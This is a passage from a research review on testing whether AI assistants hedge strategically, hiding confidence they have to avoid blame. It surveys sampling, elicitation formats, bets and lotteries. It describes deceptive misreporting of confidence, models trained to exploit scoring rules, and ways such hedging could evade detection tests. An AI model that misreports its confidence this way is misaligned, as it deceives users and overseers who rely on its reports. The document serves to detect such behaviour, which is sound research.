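Sampling each problem many times could distinguish between the two explanations of a 66% score. Suppose a tester collects 20 forced answers per problem. If the model knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest, a third of the problems should get 20 identical answers and the others should split roughly ten to ten. If the model is instead 66% confident on every problem, the leading answer should appear about 13 times in 20, and all 20 answers should match on only about one problem in 4,000. Ling and colleagues forced only one answer per problem, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is closer to the truth.

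Unlike forced accuracy, this comparison doesn't require the correct answers, because concentration is measured from the model's own answers alone. But it assumes that how often the model gives an answer reflects its credence in that answer. A model could have 66% credence in "true" and still say "true" every time, especially at a low temperature.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested when the share of samples that give an answer can be treated as the probability that the answer is right. They found that it can for base models that answer in a word or a sentence, across four datasets and models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, but not reliably after instruction tuning or when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Their explanation is that pretraining can correct a mismatch between confidence and accuracy only if the model can predict which answer it is about to give, which it usually can't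 do before working through the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the chat format makes calibration slightly worse still. When 90% of an assistant's samples give the same answer, the chance that it is right may therefore be much lower than 90%, so a tester again needs a baseline from similar questions.

Another version of the test takes less computation because it needs only two answers per question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions with and without an "I don't know" option and treated any change of answer as a sign of uncertainty. The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one science benchmark, adding the option led a Qwen model to change two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different choice. Discarding every answer that changed cut the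 average error rate from 40% to 20%, though it also discarded some correct answers.

### What a model learns when trained to predict its accuracy

Developers who have labels for some questions can train a model to predict its own accuracy, then use its predictions on questions without labels. Yax and colleagues did this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model estimated the probability that it would choose the correct option. On topics held out from training, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of only 0.04, but part of the difference may come from measuring confidence with a probe on the activations instead of a written number.

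Across all ten models, the estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and answer concentration elsewhere. When Qwen3.5-9B learned from arithmetic questions and was tested on similar ones, its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. When it learned from medical questions and was tested on medical specialties it hadn't trained on, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. The estimates were far too high on questions that a model reliably got wrong.

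Yax and colleagues distinguish two forms of metacognition, or knowledge about one's own knowledge. A model can estimate how concentrated its answers are for any question, because concentration is a property of its own answer distribution. To estimate how accurate they are, it has to learn from its record on particular topics, much as an outside observer would. The study covered fairly small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may differ.

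When a model hedges even though its sampled answers mostly agree, the innocent explanation is that it has learned how often it is wrong in that field. The study shows that models can learn this, but mainly for questions close to those they were trained on. On unfamiliar topics, the explanation is therefore less likely, and a trained confidence score adds little independent evidence because it mostly repeats what sampling would show.

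### When answers scatter for other reasons

Answers can vary across samples even when a model has a settled view. If the engineer's question doesn't say whether duplicate rows count as records, some samples may count them and others not, even if the model understands the change perfectly. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, name ambiguity as one rival cause of varied answers and indifference as another, where a model has no preference but must choose something.

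Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions intended to exclude both causes, sampled each model 20 times per question and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. For 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the entropy over these positions averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 equally common positions per question. Strong models therefore rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, which makes scattered answers from such a model more informative. However, the researchers let the models answer freely and counted a consistent refusal as a single position. A model that said "hard to say" 20 times would get a perfect score, so a tester studying hedges still has to force an answer.

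Researchers fine-tune some models on narrow data to study bad behaviour, and the results for these models were very different. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code had an average entropy of 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. This version and one trained to exploit scoring rules also did worse at school mathematics, but other fine-tuned versions contradicted themselves without doing worse at it.

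Testing whether forced guesses can expose strategic hedging would probably require training a model to hedge strategically. If that training also makes the model contradict itself, its forced answers will vary across samples and its hedges will look honest. This problem may be avoidable, because Graham and colleagues restored consistency in the one case where they tried mixing an equal amount of ordinary data into the training set.

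### False answers that repeat

The main confound is that a model can give the same false answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all agree with it. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The entropy of repeated answers separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse.

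The problem is likely to grow as models improve, because a larger share of their remaining errors will be ones they repeat across samples. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92% to 97% of the questions in an official law school admission test, and they repeated their few mistakes in all five.

Written reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and Althoubi found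 that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so majority voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

Some repeated answers don't reflect a belief. A model that says "true" whenever it is unsure will give the same answer in every sample when it is unsure about a true/false question. Asking about the negation too exposes this, because such a model will call both the claim and its negation true. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can shuffle the options to check whether the model favors a particular position.

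These checks don't detect false beliefs that a model really holds, but comparing its answers with another model's may help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A false belief is therefore less likely if a model from a different family also gives the same answer in most samples, though models with similar training data may share misconceptions.

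A model that is sure of a false answer but says "I don't know" is still withholding an answer. But it may be less sure than its samples suggest. Tan and colleagues used labeled data to train probes to separate self-consistent errors from correct answers, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86 where entropy was near chance. The activations contain some information about these errors that the samples don't, so a model that hedges on an answer it gives every time may be expressing doubt that repeated sampling can't detect.

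## Asking for confidence in different formats

Sampling a question repeatedly shows how often a model gives each answer. A tester can also keep the question and answer fixed and change how they ask for confidence, known as the elicitation format. Suppose the coding assistant has answered "no, the change won't lose records". In separate conversations, the tester shows it the question with that answer and asks for a percentage, a phrase such as "fairly confident", or one of several lettered options. In a fourth, the tester presents the answer as a colleague's and asks how likely it is to be right.

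If an assistant has a settled degree of belief, its replies in every format should reflect it. An assistant that is 90% sure shouldn't pick "mostly guessing" from a list. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from replies in several formats, using 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the inferred number explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in held-out replies. Weaker models' replies sometimes followed a shared number too, but the scale changed from one format to the next.

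### Measuring agreement between formats

Rank correlation measures whether two formats put the questions in the same order of confidence. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and it ignores the size of the values. Intraclass correlation (ICC) also requires the values to match. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions:

ICC = *V*(questions) / [*V*(questions) + *V*(formats) + *V*(residual)],

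where *V*(formats) reflects a constant gap between formats and *V*(residual) reflects all other disagreement.

Suppose the assistant states confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for four answers, and the phrases it uses for the same answers translate to 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The rank correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) is only 0.45 because the phrases are 20 points lower throughout. A model that hedged more in one format, by the same amount on every question, would therefore still get a perfect rank correlation.

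### Why the published results conflict

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. They asked the models to give their confidence as a percentage, to choose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to decide whether to answer or pass. Before the experiment, they set 0.60 as the minimum acceptable rank correlation between formats, and every pair fell far below it.

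Xia, Ulmer and colleagues found much more stability on short factual questions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026). Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across prompts, so a score of 1 means the confidence didn't change. They first reworded the instruction to answer, then separately varied how they asked for confidence, using different scales, different words for confidence, a list of phrases, and the same phrases as lettered options.

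In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had four models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, then repeat the tasks using ten phrases instead of the numbers.

| Models | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Percentage or five labels | Rank correlation | 0.126 |
| Same | Percentage or answer-or-pass | Rank correlation | −0.069 |
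| Same | Five labels or answer-or-pass | Rank correlation | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o and ten open models, 7 to 123 billion parameters | Instruction to answer | Robustness | 0.986 |
| Same | Request for confidence | Robustness | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 1–10 scale or ten phrases | ICC | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Same | ICC | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | Same | ICC | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Same | ICC | 0.78 |

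The conflict comes partly from the measures. A model that picked 90% or 95% at random each time someone asked for its confidence would have a robustness score of about 0.99 across two formats, because its answers would differ by at most five points. But its rank correlation would be about zero, because those differences would be random. The Qwen2.5 models were close to this case, with 13,121 of their 15,000 percentages at 90 or higher. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided rank correlation because it becomes unreliable when many ratings are tied.

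Model size explains some of the rest. The largest model that Ghosh and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, and Xia and colleagues found that models of up to 32 billion kept their confidence less steady than larger ones, especially with lettered phrases. Capable models also did better in Smolin and Wilder's results. But size isn't the only factor, because the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was more consistent than a Llama model more than twice as large.

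The ten phrases in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' prompt ran in order from "not at all" to "completely", so picking the eighth phrase is nearly the same task as picking the number 8. Choosing whether to answer or pass is a different task, because a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. High agreement between two ordered ten-step scales therefore doesn't show that a model's decisions to answer or pass would agree with either scale.

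### Habits that look like changes in confidence

Models give a few confidence values much more often than others. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings on the standard scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings stayed clustered near the top.

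This habit can make confidence seem to fall when the model has repeated the same number. A rating of 90 is nine-tenths of the way up a scale from 0 to 100, but only three-quarters of the way up one from 60 to 100. A tester who converts both ratings to percentages will see a drop of 15 points. The scale also affects how informative the ratings are. For every model Dai and Wang tested, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently than the usual 0 to 100.

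Turning phrases into numbers creates another artificial gap. Xia and colleagues counted "almost certain", the strongest phrase on their list, as 0.95, so a model that says 100% in one format and "almost certain" in another appears to have lost five percentage points of confidence. Human readers also disagree about which numbers such phrases stand for. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a word that some people placed near zero and others near 50%.

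The layout of the prompt can also affect the confidence a model reports. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to measure models' beliefs during a game by giving them a list of candidates and asking for a matching list of probabilities. The replies depended on how the prompt presented the candidates, so the researchers dropped this format and attached each probability to a name instead. This kind of sensitivity is a flaw in the measurement method, not evidence about a model's motives.

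### The model's own answer and someone else's

Presenting an answer as someone else's lowers a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes an experiment in which researchers placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Six open-weight models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points when the models stated a percentage and 26.8 points when they used a phrase. The corresponding gaps for GPT-5.2 were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

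The models rated all four options for each question, one at a time. Since only one option can be right, the ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the format, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The researchers had written these answers into the conversation, so the models hadn't chosen most of them. But the gap also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without options. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) similarly reports that a model's bias toward its first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

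In the first experiment, the models gained nothing from sounding sure, so a consistent shift between formats isn't enough to show that a model is hedging strategically. The shift is also the opposite of what we would expect from a model that hedges to avoid blame, which should hedge more on its own answers because a colleague's mistake doesn't count against it. If the coding assistant is less confident in "no records lost" as its own answer than as a colleague's, it is departing from the usual pattern, and the hedge deserves a closer look.

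### Identical replies that don't fit together

A model that gives almost the same answer each time a question is repeated can still contradict itself when the question changes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, using a fresh conversation for each range. Like Paleka and colleagues, they measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee, here the largest possible per unit staked.

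In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of outcomes for a stock, 0.3833 to the next range and 0.8167 to the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the combined one. A trader who divides one unit equally between backing each range and betting against the combination gains a third of that gap, about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

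Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes. Averaging the passes therefore removed little of the inconsistency. The model's views would have seemed settled to a tester who only repeated the questions.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Adding the note "I had coffee this morning, by the way" significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, and some irrelevant notes increased it about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note giving the user's gut feeling of 70% and one expressing optimism. But asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt reduced the inconsistency almost to the level that rounding would cause.

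One explanation is that the model can make its numbers add up when it sees all the questions together, but doesn't work out the related probabilities when it sees only one. Similarly, if a tester checking for hedging asks for a percentage and a phrase in the same conversation, the assistant can translate one into the other. Agreement would then show that it can convert between scales, so the formats belong in separate conversations.

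### Random and directional changes

To look for strategic hedging, a tester needs to know the direction of the changes in confidence between formats as well as their size. Some formats make a commitment easy to check, such as a plain yes or no that someone will later compare with the outcome, while others, such as "fairly likely", leave room for excuses. The tester can subtract the confidence in the checkable format from the confidence in the vague one and average the difference over many questions.

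Suppose the coding assistant assesses 100 planned database changes. If its confidence in the checkable format is 20 points higher on half of them and 20 points lower on the other half, the average difference is zero, the rank correlation is less than perfect, and the formats measure confidence poorly. If its confidence is 20 points lower on all 100, the rank correlation is perfect and the format is causing the assistant to hedge. A low rank correlation such as 0.126 is therefore evidence of poor measurement, not of strategic hedging.

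A one-directional shift can still come from habit or from converting phrases into numbers. Testers can reduce this risk by using several checkable formats and several vague ones, all worded differently. Habitual hedging should vary with the wording, while strategic hedging should appear in the checkable formats regardless of wording. None of the studies above sorted its formats this way. Offering bets or changing the chance that an answer will be checked would test the same prediction more directly.

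In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, the models' stated confidence was probably misleading, which made their decisions to pass look like strategic hedging. When wrong answers lost points, the models still passed 26.8% of the time after giving a confidence of 90% or more. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two, so answering at 90% confidence had an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points, compared with zero for passing. But on the 842 questions for which the researchers could compare all the confidence signals, the models were right only 28% of the time, so passing would often have been the better choice. A tester has to find out which format carries information about accuracy before treating a mismatch between formats as a sign that the model is concealing an answer.

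Stable confidence across formats is weak evidence of honesty, because a strategic hedger could say "50%" or "about even" every time. Xia and colleagues simulated a model that always says 50%. It scored 1.00 on stability, because it gave the same confidence to answers with the same meaning, and zero on sensitivity, because its confidence never changed when the answer did. The stated confidence of real models came close to this, with stability of 0.98 to 1.00 and sensitivity of 0.03 to 0.08 across four datasets. When the same models judged their answers, the probability they gave to the word "true" had a sensitivity of 0.18 to 0.28, so they distinguished between answers more than their stated confidence showed. Stable doubt is better evidence of honest uncertainty if the same model is more confident on questions where its forced guesses agree.

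## Offering bets and payoffs

A model is usually not penalized when it gives "about 50%" but could have given 90%. A bet makes the model's payoff depend on its choices, so a tester can infer a degree of belief from those choices and compare it with the stated one.

Suppose the coding assistant says there is about a 50% chance that the database change will keep every record. In a separate conversation, the tester offers a bet that wins *W* points if the claim is true and loses *L* points if it is false. If the assistant's degree of belief is *p*, the expected payoff is

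*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only when *p* > *L*/(*W* + *L*). An assistant that maximises its expected payoff accepts only above that threshold. If it risks 4 points to win 1, the threshold is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. With a real belief of 50%, it would expect to lose 1.5 points. Accepting therefore implies a belief of at least 80%, far above the stated 50%.

A single bet gives only an upper or lower bound on the assistant's confidence in a claim. If the assistant accepts a bet that risks 4 points to win 1 but declines one that risks 9 to win 1, its confidence is between 80% and 90%. The tester should choose odds that would separate a real hedge from a strategic one, because an assistant that is 50% sure and one that is 90% sure will both risk 1 point to win 2. The tester should also offer bets on the opposite claim, since an assistant that says "about 50%" could be confident that the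 claim is false.

A tester can present the same decision threshold in different ways. Suppose the assistant loses 2 points for missing a data loss and 1 point for a false alarm. If the probability of data loss is *q*, staying silent loses 2*q* points on average and warning loses 1 − *q*, so the assistant should warn when *q* is above 1/3. A bet that wins 2 points if data is lost and loses 1 otherwise has the same threshold, and so does an instruction to warn when the probability is above 1/3. An assistant that maximises its expected payoff makes the same decision each time.

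### How caution distorts a bet

A cautious assistant may give losses more weight than gains. If it treats each point lost as *k* points, the threshold becomes *kL*/(*W* + *kL*). At *k* = 2, it needs a belief of 89% before it will risk 4 points to win 1. Declining then no longer shows that its belief is below 80%, but accepting still shows that it is above 80%. An assistant that gives losses less weight than gains may accept the bet without being confident. At *k* = 1/4, the threshold falls to 50%, so an assistant that honestly says "about 50%" might take the bet.

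Choosing between two gambles with the same prize removes much of this distortion. One gamble pays 100 points if the claim is true. The other is a lottery that pays 100 points with a known probability *r*. If the assistant puts a value *u* on winning and *v* on not winning, it prefers to bet on the claim when

*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* > *ru* + (1 − *r*)*v*.

As long as the assistant would rather win, this simplifies to *p* > *r*. The values cancel because both gambles have the same two outcomes, so the assistant's caution makes no difference. The tester raises *r* in steps, and the point where the assistant switches to the lottery gives its degree of belief.

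Some distortion can remain because people often prefer known odds to unknown ones. A model that learned this preference from human text would switch to the lottery too early for both the claim and its negation, so the two switching points would add up to less than 100%.

Models differ in how cautious they are. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, and varied the sure amount to measure how much each model valued the gamble. GPT-4.1 valued it at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token. Most of the newest models were close to neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and its choices depended more on the setting.

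All four frontier models that faced larger gambles also became more cautious as the stakes grew. As the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount on the gamble rose from about 10% to 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to applying a discount of about 8%.

If a model's caution is stable across tasks, a tester could measure it on gambles with known odds and correct for it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. Five kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The correction is therefore safest when the known gambles have the same subject and stakes as the bets.

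All these stakes are hypothetical, so one could object that they give the model no incentive. Yamin and colleagues agree that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine how much computing power an AI received, how strongly developers would steer it toward helpful behaviour, or how much money a person got. Eight of the nine models changed their choices, nearly always toward the sure amount. The researchers take no position on whether the models treated these consequences as real.

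Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether other models would solve mathematics and logic problems. Betting in an invented currency didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their predictions, but the bets gave a useful signal of the models' confidence that yes-or-no predictions lacked.

A bet can reveal a model's belief even if the model gains nothing from the payoffs, as long as it follows them as instructions. If the model still hedges when offered a bet, the result is harder to interpret, because points in a prompt may not outweigh the incentive to give vague answers that it learned in training.

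### One degree of belief behind sixteen replies

If bets and stated probabilities come from the same belief, one should predict the other. Smolin and Wilder tested this using 16 replies from each of nine models to every case. Three replies were reports: a probability, a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The other twelve presented each of four thresholds (33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%) in three ways: as an explicit threshold, as how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and as a bet.

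Their statistical model gives each case a single number *z*, the degree of belief, and uses it to predict every decision *j*:

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* logit(*z*),

where *aⱼ* = 1 means taking the action, such as screening the patient or accepting the bet, and logit(*x*) is log[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. The slope *βⱼ* controls how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and *αⱼ* shifts the point at which the model is evenly split. With *β* = 5 and *α* = 6.93, for example, a model acts half the time at a belief of 20%, 94% of the time at 30% and 2% of the time at 10%. The stated probability sets the scale of *z*.

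After fitting these equations, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, inferred *z* from the reports and predicted the decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, a version of AUROC that also works for replies with more than two possible values. Predictions for highly capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95.

In a harder test, the equations were fitted to two of the three ways of presenting a threshold and used to predict the third, for example predicting bets from thresholds and costs. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, explaining about 60% to 80% of the variation, even when the subject area was also new, but predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other replies together. Asking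 a capable model for a probability is therefore almost as informative as offering it a series of bets, as long as it has no reason to hedge.

But accurate predictions don't rule out hedging. For example, a model might halve the distance between its belief and 50% before reporting it, so that 90% becomes 70% and 20% becomes 35%. A single number would still predict all its replies, because *α* and *β* can adjust for the shift. The thresholds would reveal the hedge, because the model would accept a bet with a 20% threshold only when its stated probability exceeded 35%.

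Smolin and Wilder compared the thresholds too. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the instructed ones, so it showed little sign of such a shift. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, which the researchers note could be risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder also gave each case two numbers, which could have represented one belief for reports and another for decisions, but this didn't improve the predictions.

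Because none of the thresholds was above one third, a model that says 50% but believes 90% would accept every bet, and so would a model that honestly believes 50%. To expose the first model, a tester needs less generous odds, such as risking 4 points to win 1.

Separate conversations add some noise, because the model reasons afresh in each. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a case. So a bet and a report can disagree because the model reached a different belief in each conversation. Copying the same reasoning into both conversations before asking for a number or offering a bet would reduce this problem.

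### Bets that contradict the stated belief

Older models did much worse at betting on their beliefs. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first used a fair coin to check that the models understood betting. Each model had $100, and the market price implied a 25% chance of heads. A model should stake everything on heads to maximise its expected money, or a third to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, a standard way to represent caution. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best bet every time, and only Gemma 2 9B bet on the wrong side.

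The main experiment used questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The researchers measured each model's belief about an event, then separately offered it bets at the site's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side consistent with its measured belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of their money, most models' bets were, on average, further from the best bets than betting nothing would have been.

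Caution should change only the size of the stake, so it can't explain why the models chose the wrong side. The models probably weren't choosing at random either, since each model's choices of side under the two goals correlated at about 0.9. Pal and colleagues suggest that their measures of confidence missed the beliefs the models acted on, or that the models had no fixed beliefs.

The models may also have backed the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 85%, the profitable bet is against the event, but a model that backs the likelier outcome will bet on it. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake because both sides were equally likely.

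Models with better-calibrated confidence weren't reliably more consistent. Across all the experiments in the study, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. In another experiment, models could use a search tool when unsure of an answer. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some models the two were almost unrelated. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between stated beliefs and moves in Regent Chess, a game with hidden information.

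Models sometimes appear to hedge because they have misunderstood the bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for fair odds on its own answers, gave 1:1 in 81% of cases. Taken literally, these odds mean 50% confidence, but the paper suggests that the model misunderstood the question. A model is less likely to make this error when it only has to accept or decline a bet with stated payoffs.

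A model's choices can also change while its beliefs stay the same. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 frontier models to predict the direction of a market when the question was impossible to answer. The models committed to a direction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when it came with the most professional-looking market data, but their stated probabilities barely moved. A tester should therefore show the same material when offering the bet as when asking for a probability, because a difference in material may itself cause a mismatch.

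### Tests that make no assumption about goals

Every inference from a bet so far assumes that we know what the model is maximising. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that don't need this assumption. Models read about a patient and stated the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred.

The first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has. If seeing the model's decision helps an observer who already has that probability predict the patient's true condition better, the model had information that the probability left out. The second test checks that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts toward actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

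Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four models and four diagnostic tasks. All 16 model-task combinations failed the first test. Adding the decision reduced the observer's prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. In the second test, choices clearly moved in the expected direction in nine combinations and clearly in the opposite direction in one. Results for the other six were consistent with no change between some levels of stated probability.

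The first test would catch a model that reports 50% for every patient but diagnoses them well. It would miss the model that reports a probability halfway between its belief and 50%, because an observer could recover the belief from each report. That model would also pass the second test, since to someone who doesn't know its goals, it would look honestly uncertain but unusually willing to act. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting. The first test also requires knowing which patients have the disease, so it isn't label-free.

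Stating the payoffs removes the ambiguity about goals, provided the model can follow them. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss from a poor decision into two parts. Belief loss is the extra loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the true one. The optimisation residual is the difference in loss between the action the model took and the action its stated probability implied.

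Suppose the true probability is 90%, a false alarm loses 8 points and a miss loses 2, so acting is worthwhile above 80%. A model that says 50% shouldn't act according to its stated probability, and not acting has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. If it acts anyway, the expected loss is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The belief loss is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, and the residual is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. A negative residual means the model chose a better action than its stated probability implied, as we would expect if it hedged despite having a usable answer.

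The researchers gave models tables of past cases from which they could work out the true probability. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 made every decision correctly on the simplest tables. Without reasoning, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied the probability. Some mismatches between beliefs and actions therefore occur because the model fails to work out which action is better.

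Training can also cause a mismatch between a model's decisions and its stated probabilities. When Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for its decisions, the decisions improved much more than the stated probabilities did. A model trained this way may act on information that its stated probabilities don't reflect, even though the omission earns no reward.

### Changing what a hedge earns

If the assistant says "about 50%" and then risks 4 points to win 1, it probably has a usable answer. The doubtful wording could still be a habit rather than a strategy. To tell which it is, the tester has to change how the hedge is scored. Stating a scoring rule does this. For example, Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a given level.

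Under such a rule, a higher threshold should lead to more abstention. In the small open models that Moon tested, raising it from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 5.5 percentage points. When the prompt included the line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain", abstention fell by 0.8 points, but it was already above 90% and had little room to rise. Wording had a larger effect. Without that line, average abstention was between 9% and 35% across four versions of the prompt for a 75% threshold.

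This looks like habitual hedging, but the models may also have been unable to apply the rule. To check, Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A model that can't use a payoff in the prompt won't respond to it strategically either. Qwen3-14B is more informative because it scored 0.46 in this check, yet its abstention rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold for its own answers went from 50% to 90%.

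Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow two thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, which wasn't in the training data, the model answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%. The payoffs hadn't changed, so this abstention depended on the prompt's wording.

Frontier models respond more to stated payoffs. According to Moon, the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, higher penalties barely changed how often the models abstained. Those models would have avoided much of their loss by abstaining according to their own stated confidence. Shifting internal confidence directly is a better test of whether it drives abstention.

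A tester should therefore start with questions where the prompt supplies the probability. If the model chooses correctly on those, its response to payoffs on its own answers becomes informative. Otherwise, the tester can infer little about why the model hedges from a hedge that stays the same when the payoffs change.

### When the model gains by declining

A model that hedges to avoid blame can also decline bets for the same reason. If the coding assistant turns down every bet on its answer, it could be honestly unsure, cautious or strategic, so its refusals do little to confirm that the hedge is honest. Offering bets is more informative when the model accepts one, because that can contradict its hedge.

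Lotteries with known odds make blanket refusal easier to detect. Suppose the assistant chooses a 30% lottery over a bet that no records will be lost, and also over a bet that some will. These choices imply that it gives each claim a probability below 30%, even though one of them must be true. A preference for known odds could cause a milder version of this pattern, so the tester should compare these choices with the assistant's choices on questions where it has no reason to avoid committing.

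Larger prizes can also help distinguish hedging from honest uncertainty. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of its answer, but staying vague is worth 5 points to it. It can bet on its answer or choose a lottery with an 80% chance of winning the same prize. Betting on its answer raises its expected winnings by a tenth of the prize, so it should choose the lottery when the prize is below 50 points and its own answer when the prize is above 50. An assistant that is honestly 50% sure should choose the lottery whatever the prize. Ordinary bets would be harder to interpret because caution can grow with the stakes, but here both options offer the same prize.

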